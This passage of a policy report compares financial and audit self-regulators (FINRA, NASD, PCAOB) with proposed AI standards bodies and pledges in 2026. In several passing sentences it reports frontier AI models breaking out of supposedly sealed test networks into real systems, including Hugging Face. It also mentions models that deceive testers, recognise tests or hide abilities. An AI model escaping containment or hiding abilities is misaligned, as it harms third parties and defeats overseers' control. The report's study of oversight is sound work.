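The voting system would need more changes. Utilities supported binding rules partly because a careless neighbour could black them out, so the victims of bad practice had votes in NERC. Victims of a leaky AI test, such as Hugging Face, would have no vote in a body that only developers and testers could join. An AI standards body could give them their own voting class. If only a handful of developers belonged, it should also prevent two or three of them from blocking a rule.

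## Stockbrokers and company auditors: self-regulation under a government supervisor

Decades before Congress put NERC under FERC, it made a similar arrangement for stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation, writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects the brokers and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets, supervises it. AI companies that want a standards body have named FINRA as their model. Company auditors avoided close government supervision for much longer. They reviewed one another's work until 2002, when Congress created a board to inspect them after the energy company Enron collapsed.

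Both arrangements rely on the SEC, which has not always been a dependable supervisor. FINRA's predecessor failed to act on signs that dealers were overcharging investors, and the SEC acted only after two academics exposed the practice. Since 2025 the SEC has been shrinking the auditors' board.

### How joining became compulsory

The federal appeals court ruling *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2024) traces the industry's self-policing to 1791, when New York traders agreed on fourteen rules and shut out anyone who broke them. Stock exchanges later added hearings, suspensions and expulsions. Congress left the exchanges largely alone until after the crash of 1929. In 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required the exchanges to register with it.

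But many shares didn't trade on an exchange, and the SEC was too small to watch all the dealers who traded them. Rather than enlarge the SEC, Congress passed the Maloney Act of 1938, which let dealers form associations that would write rules and discipline their members under SEC supervision. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC, wanted the industry to "take the leadership with Government playing a residual role". In 1939 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became the first of these associations.

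Joining was voluntary at first, but the act let NASD members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so a dealer outside the association paid more for the same shares. Since 1975 Congress has required the SEC to approve rule changes before they take effect. The SEC can also add or delete rules itself, which FERC can't do with NERC's standards. Since 1983 Congress has required nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm to form FINRA, which is now the only association of its kind.

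### What FINRA does with its members' money

FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry ones. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from large firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from small firms. This prevents large firms from filling all the industry seats.

FINRA (2026) budgeted $1.22 billion for operating expenses in 2026, about 10% less than in 2025, after offering staff buyouts and merging departments. It expected $1.62 billion in revenue. About two-thirds of that comes from fees based on each firm's income, trading and number of brokers, most of the rest comes from services such as licensing exams, and none comes from taxpayers. FINRA leaves fines out of the budget, and its board must separately approve how it spends them. This is sensible, because a regulator that needed fines to pay its staff would have an incentive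 to find violations where there were none.

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered brokers. FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, or about one per firm every three years, although it examines riskier firms more often. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations that began with a specific concern, such as a complaint. FINRA can't prosecute anyone, but it referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

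A disputed disciplinary case normally goes through these stages:

1. FINRA's enforcement staff investigate and file a complaint.
2. A FINRA panel holds a hearing and decides on any penalty.
3. The firm or broker can appeal to a second FINRA body, and FINRA's board may also review the result.
4. The SEC can review the case afresh and confirm, change or cancel the penalty.
5. A federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision.

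Most cases settle long before the last stage. The table combines FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 with its annual report for 2025. The 2025 fines come from FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* and may not be exactly comparable with the earlier figures, which include profits that offenders had to give up.

| Year | Fines | Repayments to customers | Firms expelled | People barred | People suspended |
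|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $60.7 million | $25.2 million | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | $97.9 million | $47.0 million | 1 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | $64.4 million | $26.2 million | 7 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | $103.2 million | $7.5 million | 5 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | $75.6 million | $24.0 million | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | $74.2 million | $17.1 million | 1 | 187 | 235 |

FINRA is willing to end brokers' careers, but it rarely expels a firm. A single case can also change the totals substantially. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases in its own way, found that disciplinary actions fell by 22% in 2025. According to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*, total fines would have fallen too without a $26 million fine against the trading app Robinhood.

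FINRA's 2025 accounts also include $150 million in rebates to members, about twice what it fined them. The comparison shows how small the fines were, but the rebates aren't evidence of favouritism, because heavy trading had produced more fees than FINRA needed.

Falling sanctions could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard for misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides better evidence on brokers' conduct, using the disciplinary histories that FINRA publishes. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm. FINRA evidently leaves many known offenders in the industry, although outsiders could discover this only because the records are public.

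### The prices that Nasdaq dealers avoided

The NASD's worst failure concerned Nasdaq, the electronic stock market that it owned and was supposed to police. A Nasdaq dealer offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, and earned the difference, called the spread. Dozens of dealers might quote prices for the same popular share, and competition between them should have kept the spread small.

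Shares then traded in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (William Christie and Paul Schultz, 1994) compared 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares in 1991 with 100 shares of similar price and company size on the New York and American stock exchanges. Quotes on the exchanges used all the eighths, but 70 of the 100 Nasdaq shares, including Apple's, were almost never quoted at prices ending in one, three, five or seven eighths.

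If every quote falls on an even eighth, the spread is at least a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again would therefore lose at least $250 to the spread, but might have lost only $125 if quotes had also used odd eighths.

Christie and Schultz considered several innocent explanations. Traders sometimes prefer round prices because they make bargaining quicker, especially for expensive or volatile shares, but this didn't explain the difference between Nasdaq and the exchanges. Neither did trading volume or the other usual influences on spreads. Any dealer could have broken the pattern by posting an odd eighth, so practically all of them must have avoided doing so. Christie and Schultz had no recordings or documents to prove an agreement, and asked only whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

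The dealers' reaction made the case much stronger. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft started using odd eighths, and average spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. Some economists, including the Nobel laureate Merton Miller, still pointed out that prices cluster on round numbers even in perfectly competitive markets, but that doesn't easily explain why dealers would drop a harmless habit overnight because of a newspaper story.

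The Justice Department and the SEC investigated, and obtained recordings of traders' telephone calls. In its August 1996 report on the NASD and Nasdaq, the SEC found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and put pressure on those who broke it. It also blamed the NASD, which had seen signs of the convention by 1990 and done little about them. Dealers had too much influence over how the NASD was run, and the NASD had been reluctant to discipline the firms that made its market a success.

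The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. By then it had already begun to restructure, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. It moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from Nasdaq and gave the public more seats on its boards. It later sold Nasdaq, and FINRA's financial reserves originally came from that sale. Twenty-four dealers settled with the Justice Department, and dealers paid investors about $1 billion to settle private lawsuits.

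The NASD had statutory backing, compulsory membership and a federal supervisor with power over its rules, but it still missed a practice that affected most of its largest shares. Anyone with the data could have found the practice by counting quotes. Publishing data about members' conduct seems to have been at least as useful here as supervision, much as public emissions records exposed the weakness of Responsible Care.

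The AI industry could easily recreate the old NASD's conflict of interest. A standards body that also promoted its members' models, or lobbied for its members, would have the same reason to avoid embarrassing those members.

### Alpine's constitutional challenge

Alpine Securities, a small brokerage, has spent several years trying to have FINRA declared unconstitutional. In 2018 Alpine began losing money and raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. After customers complained, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had charged unreasonable fees and taken customers' securities. In 2022 the panel ordered it to repay customers, stop the charges and leave the industry. Alpine's appeal within FINRA suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop the charges.

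Alpine sued that October. FINRA then accused it of breaking the order more than 35,000 times and started a fast-track case to expel it. In that kind of case, expulsion takes effect as soon as FINRA decides, and the SEC can review it only afterwards.

The firm argues that if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much government power, and that if it is part of the government, its officials should be appointed and supervised as the Constitution requires for government officers. The first argument relies on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may help to regulate only if a government agency can approve, reject or change its decisions.

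In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit accepted part of the first argument, holding that fast-track expulsion without prior SEC review was probably unconstitutional. Federal law bars an expelled firm from trading securities, and a firm that has lost its whole business can't wait months for the SEC to overturn the expulsion. The court told FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine's time to seek review had run out, but it let the fast-track case go ahead. The ruling was preliminary. It didn't affect lesser penalties, because FINRA can return a fine or lift an order if it later loses.

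Judge Justin Walker wanted to go much further, writing that FINRA is "likely a private entity exercising significant executive authority" (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality*, 2024). On that view, most of FINRA's enforcement would be in doubt. The majority answered that brokers' associations had fined members and held hearings long before Congress was involved.

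The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025 (Supreme Court, *No. 24-904*, 2025). The case went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell, who dismissed it on 23 April 2026. Howell held that FINRA is private and that the SEC has enough control over it. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). The eighth was that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury. Howell had no power to decide it, because a firm has to take that claim directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026).

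Alpine said it would appeal, but it has already won one lasting change. FINRA rewrote its rules and can no longer expel any firm before an SEC review. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases, who calls SEC review "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from the record that FINRA compiled. He has a point about the evidence, but the SEC can still reject FINRA's conclusions.

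The jury question may be the bigger threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC can't impose fines for fraud in its own tribunals without offering a jury trial. In June 2026 another appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but questioned whether such cases also need juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). If FINRA had to go to court for every contested fine, its discipline would be slower and more expensive.

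### Accountants who reviewed each other

Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Card-security assessors face the same conflict of interest. It was often worse for large accounting firms, because a client might also be buying millions of dollars' worth of consulting from them.

In 1976 a US Senate staff report proposed that the government take over setting accounting and auditing standards. The accountants' professional body responded the next year with its own programme. Firms that joined had to let another accounting firm review their quality controls every three years, and a Public Oversight Board monitored the reviews. The profession paid for the board. In 2000, when the SEC wanted the board to investigate whether the biggest firms were independent of their clients, the accountants' committee that controlled the money refused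 to fund the work.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron had been hiding debts and inflating its profits, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. A month later Andersen announced that its latest peer review, by its rival Deloitte & Touche, had found its quality controls sound.

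Deloitte's peer review of Andersen hadn't certified Enron's accounts. Peer reviews examined a firm's procedures and a sample of its audits, so a firm could pass and still have got one client badly wrong. But Andersen's Houston office had been failing one of the firm's most important clients and had destroyed Enron documents that autumn. A review system that found nothing there worth a warning gave investors little information, and none of the largest firms had ever failed a peer review.

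Big accounting firms seem not to have felt the shared threat that keeps INPO's visiting peers strict. A rival's scandal might bring them new clients, and a firm that reviewed a rival harshly invited a harsh review in return. They were wrong about the threat. Andersen lost its clients and its right to audit public companies within months, and another of its clients, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month.

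The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), another private non-profit under the SEC. Unlike peer review and FINRA, it isn't governed by the industry. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be or have been certified accountants. Companies listed on the stock market pay most of its costs through a compulsory fee. Each year the PCAOB inspects every firm with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. It can fine or ban auditors.

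The act also requires the PCAOB to publish the faults it finds in individual audits, which it does without naming the clients. It keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes it only if the firm hasn't dealt with it by then. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly and is a reasonable middle course between INPO's secrecy and full disclosure.

### Who should pay the checker?

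Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave the job of hiring auditors to a committee of directors who don't work for the company. These changes reduce the conflict of interest, but companies still pay their auditors, so an auditor who upsets a client can still lose the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a more thorough remedy on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditor who measured their emissions, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers chose the auditor by lot, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the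 factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. It is still much better evidence than the complaints about card-security assessors, because the factories were otherwise comparable. A body for AI testing could adopt the whole arrangement without a law if its members agreed. They would pay into a common fund, and the body would assign each of them an assessor.

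### What the inspection results measure

The audit deficiency that gets the most attention in PCAOB inspections is signing off on accounts without enough evidence to support the opinion. An AI tester's work would be deficient in the same sense if the tester certified that a network was isolated without testing the connection, even if the network turned out to be isolated.

Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the four largest firms, the Big Four, had a combined deficiency rate of 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. The table gives the rates for the following years, from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

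| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rate among all the firms the PCAOB inspected, large and small, was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

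These rates probably overstate the share of all audits that are bad, because inspectors choose most audits for looking risky and only some at random. A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a defence of the profession by its trade body, points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. That is somewhat reassuring, but an auditor who hasn't gathered the evidence is less likely to find errors.

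Firms can also prepare for an inspection if they learn what it will cover. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB was about to inspect, through former PCAOB employees it had hired, and used them to improve its paperwork before the inspections. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating by its staff on training exams. An AI developer that learned which transcripts an inspector planned to read could prepare in a similar way.

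There is better evidence that inspections improve audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because certain countries refused entry to its inspectors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that shut inspectors out may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

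### Did audits improve or inspectors relax?

The drop in 2025 is suspiciously large. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%.

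Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Firms see a draft report and can object to it in private. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 two were dated 21 May, PricewaterhouseCoopers' 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July, which might mean that the last two firms had objected. The PCAOB's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young, whose rate fell furthest among the Big Four. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process, and he doesn't know whether either official took part in decisions about the firm.

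The evidence against him is also fairly good. Preliminary results had already pointed to an improvement in 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply. Inspectors were still finding many faults elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of the audits of brokerages they examined in 2025 fell short, down from more than 75% the year before. The Big Four's rate has also swung before, falling slowly through the 2010s and then rising sharply, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*.

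But audit regulators worldwide found slightly more problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, and it's unclear why American firms improved so quickly while their foreign partners didn't. Most likely the audits did get better and something else also reduced the number of findings, perhaps the choice of audits to inspect or more leniency in borderline cases. In October 2026 a PCAOB staff report described continued improvement across a broad range of firms (covered in Bramwell 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Only the draft findings could settle why the American results improved, and the law keeps those confidential.

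### Shrinking the auditors' board

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate removed that provision, but the SEC then achieved some of the same effect itself by replacing all but one of the board's members, cutting its budget and requiring large staff reductions. A 2010 Supreme Court ruling had made the members easier to replace by striking down the rule that the SEC could remove them only for good cause.

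The new PCAOB chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to change how the board inspects firms, Cohn (2026) reported in June (*PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). That month the board proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the quality control standard on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In August the PCAOB announced that it would close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

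Penalties have fallen as well. JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* puts fines in auditing cases at $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total but above the average for the previous five years. The PCAOB completed 73% of the year's cases in the first six months, before its previous chair left in July. According to Accounting Today, it's unclear whether the SEC intends to take over enforcement against auditors.

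Supporters of these changes can argue that the SEC could do the same work without a second bureaucracy, and that an inspector who faults half of all audits may be objecting to minor paperwork errors. The first argument would be stronger if the SEC had promised to keep the inspections and publish the results. In any case, a statute didn't protect the PCAOB from a supervisor that wanted it to do less. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so it could weaken the board without going back to Congress.

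### What FINRA owes to statute

An AI body could copy many of FINRA's governance rules by writing them into its constitution. It could have more public governors than industry governors, keep fines out of its budget, reserve seats for small testing firms and publish its decisions. But it could not get most of FINRA's power over brokers this way, because that power comes from federal law.

| Feature of FINRA | What federal law contributes | A body without a statute |
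|---|---|---|
| Membership | Firms can't trade securities for the public unless they join | Developers could stay out or leave |
| Fees | A firm that stops paying risks its right to do business | Members could withhold money to stop an investigation |
| Demands for records and testimony | FINRA has no subpoenas, but can bar a broker who refuses to answer | Refusing would cost a developer its membership at most |
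| Expulsion | The firm has to stop trading securities | The developer could go on testing and selling models |
| Approval of rules | The SEC publishes proposals for comment, and can reject or rewrite rules | Nobody outside the body would have to agree |
| Review of discipline | The SEC and then a federal court can overturn a penalty | A member could appeal only within the body or sue under its contract |
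| Protection from lawsuits | Courts largely exempt rules under close SEC supervision from antitrust law, and shield FINRA from most damages claims over its regulatory work | Ordinary antitrust and contract law would apply |

Access to records matters most for shared evaluation practices, because an inspector has to read transcripts of tests in which nobody reported a problem. Brokers can lose their careers for refusing to hand over records, but an AI developer that refused to hand over transcripts could resign from a voluntary body, cite its need to protect trade secrets and continue as before.

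The legal protection did not cover the Nasdaq dealers' pricing convention, because the SEC had never approved it. But FINRA can do things that would be legally risky for competitors acting alone. It still applies a 1943 guideline that treats commissions above 5% as generally unreasonable, and it can remove a rival of its members from the market. An AI body without a government supervisor could probably set containment rules with little legal risk, but it would need a lawyer's advice before expelling a company, because that company's competitors would have voted for the expulsion.

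Contracts could do some of what the statute does. If large customers or cloud providers agreed to deal only with members, leaving would be expensive, as staying out of the NASD was for dealers before 1983. But such a joint agreement would raise the antitrust risk again. The NASD's members could refuse discounts to outsiders only because the Maloney Act expressly allowed it.

FINRA is a poor precedent for founding a private body first and asking for legal powers later, because Congress passed the Maloney Act before FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, existed. NERC is a much closer precedent, and its first enforceable standards came 39 years after it was founded.

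## The standards body and pledges proposed by AI companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a private standards body before any law gives it power, as American electricity companies did in 1968. The three AI companies first wanted government supervision but didn't get it. Six companies also signed a safety pledge at the White House in September 2026. The plan for a standards body came from worries about releasing dangerous models, so only parts of it are relevant to accidents during tests.

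### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum set up an AI safety fund of more than $10 million, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (财联社, 2026). It also publishes advice on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and working with outside assessors. Members can ignore the advice, and the Forum has announced no inspections or penalties.

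Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belonged to the Forum when their models broke into real systems in 2026. Blaming the Forum would be unfair, because it never agreed to check anyone's tests. But three years of meetings and publications evidently didn't stop members from relying on networks they wrongly believed were sealed.

The Forum may be better at passing on information. Three of its members have used it to warn each other about attempts to copy their models, and it could circulate accident reports in the same way. Irregular's faulty test environment affected several developers, so a quick report from the first developer to notice could have warned the rest.

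### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a much stronger organisation. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that passes the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", wherever it comes from and whether or not its maker lets the public download it.
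2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release. This is voluntary at first.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. The developer and the body deal with any critical weaknesses that appear after release.
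5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

The body would revise its tests about every quarter. It would consult developers at first but eventually write tests the developers had never seen, so they couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown. Industry would provide most of the money. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority and said he hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

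Other company leaders wanted something similar. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all favoured outside testing before release and a body that could certify compliance and limit access to the most dangerous systems.

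Only the fifth step would give the body real power, because a developer that lost access to the American market would lose a large part of its income. That step would almost certainly need a law. Until one passes, a developer could share its model the day before release and still comply with the proposal, since 30 days is a maximum.

The proposal also does little about the dangers that testing itself poses. Hassabis published it two days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in and a week before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. A review shortly before release comes too late to govern the tests a developer runs while building a model, and at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The new body would also run many high-risk evaluations itself, on models from every leading developer. AISI's accident in July showed that an expert public tester can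 also fail to contain agents, so the body would need to follow strict containment rules and let an outsider check its compliance.

### The White House version

The government had already begun to control models, but without settled rules. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that didn't require companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Later that month, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and it spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

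Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A standards body would at least give them a known procedure, so they had commercial as well as safety reasons to want one. The utilities that founded NERC after a bill failed in Congress had a similar motive, though the AI companies had already experienced government intervention.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, would help set the standards. The plan left open who would pay, which tests the body would run and what exactly the SEC would do. The SEC has supervised private regulators for decades, but it has no obvious expertise in isolating the networks used to test AI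 models.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). By 28 August the draft had stalled (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body*). It had failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

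### A Standards Authority without the government

Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting since July, and when the executive order stalled, they decided to go ahead alone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body had apparently not launched by early December.

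*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists three reported tasks: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The last two could help with shared evaluation practices. Incident rules could set deadlines for telling victims and require developers to search old transcripts. Certification could require an auditor to test whether a network is sealed. But the incident rules could cover only released models, which would exclude almost all of the accidents of 2026.

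The companies have not said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. It could presumably expel the member or refuse it a certificate, but either penalty would matter only if customers, insurers or governments cared.

Other basic questions also seem open, including who would choose each developer's auditor and who would see the results. If developers can choose among certified auditors, the Authority will repeat the main weakness of card security. It could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself.

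The choice of chief executive will give some indication of how independent the Authority is. According to 财联社, the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. His contacts might help him persuade the government to support the Authority later. But critics could reasonably ask whether a former investor and political adviser would be willing to punish Google.

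Only three companies are behind the plan. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are not among its reported founders, and neither is any Chinese developer. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released a model called Kimi K3 in July that rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A testing rule that binds only three developers would be worth having, since those three have had most of the known accidents, but they would find it harder to keep if they lost customers with each month of careful testing.

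### A "morally binding" commitment

In late September Trump held a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, which produced a document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, names six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Commitment has four points, which press summaries describe in slightly different ways. Together, Duball and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* mention these elements:

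- internal controls on frontier models
- monitoring of what the models can do
- independent audits
- oversight by each company's board of directors

The document also leaves room for federal legislation later.

The Commitment had some unlikely supporters. Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed the standards body. Two weeks before, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had called warnings about AI destroying humanity "irresponsible", and Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes". Their signatures may mean that they changed their minds, or that the Commitment involved little that they weren't already doing.

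CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the standards as voluntary, so "morally binding" seems to mean that a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but no penalty under the document itself. A regulator might still be able to act if a company publicly claimed to follow the Commitment and didn't, because American law forbids deceiving customers. The penalty would be for the false claim, so a company could avoid the risk by claiming less.

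A promise to this White House may carry a little more weight than that, because the administration had effectively frozen one signatory's best models in June and companies have reason to keep its goodwill. But goodwill is an unreliable way to enforce a containment rule. Officials may overlook a serious accident at a favored company or punish a disfavored one for something unrelated to safety.

The effect of these proposals therefore depends on the audits. If an auditor checks only whether a company has a monitoring policy and a board committee, the result could resemble third-party certification in Responsible Care, which had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. An auditor who reads transcripts and tries to send a signal out of a supposedly sealed network would find out much more.

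| | Who takes part | Who would check | Cost of breaking the rules | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large companies by 2024 | Nobody | None announced | None |
| Hassabis's proposal | Any developer with a model above the thresholds | The body itself, with public agencies | None at first, then loss of the US market | Oversight of the body |
| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Outside auditors that it certifies | Undecided | None planned |
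| Joint Commitment | Six signatories | Independent auditors | Embarrassment, and perhaps official displeasure | The president signed it, but it gives no agency new powers |

### How much an outsider needs to see

An auditor can find only what the developer lets it examine. Researchers usually call access to a model "black-box" when an outsider can only send it prompts and read the answers, and "white-box" when the outsider can also study or alter its internal workings. A developer may also give access between these two levels by switching off the safeguards or revealing the model's step-by-step reasoning. Most of the debate over access concerns how well outsiders can measure a model's dangers, but checking whether a developer tests safely takes different evidence.

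| Access | What an outsider could learn about the model | What an outsider could learn about the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers only | How the released product behaves | Almost nothing |
| Safeguards off, reasoning visible | How well it can hack, and whether it looks for ways out of a test | Little, unless the outsider uses the developer's own test environment |
| Internal workings | Possibly whether it recognises tests or hides abilities | Little |
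| Transcripts, network settings, contracts and staff | How it behaved in past tests | Whether the network was sealed, who was watching and how fast they stopped a run |

An assessor could therefore have complete access to a model and still miss every break-in that happened at Irregular. An assessor checking only containment wouldn't need access to the model's internal workings, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. This should make shared evaluation practices somewhat easier to verify, although transcripts of hacking tests are sensitive too.

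The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July, points out that companies currently give outsiders access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, and separately for each release. A developer that disliked a report could decline to invite the reviewer back.

A company may also insist on the right to redact the report, as OpenAI did with METR's account of the Hugging Face accident. METR stated whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions, and every reviewer could easily do the same. A second reviewer, chosen by somebody else, could read the redacted parts and confirm that statement.

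### Five design questions

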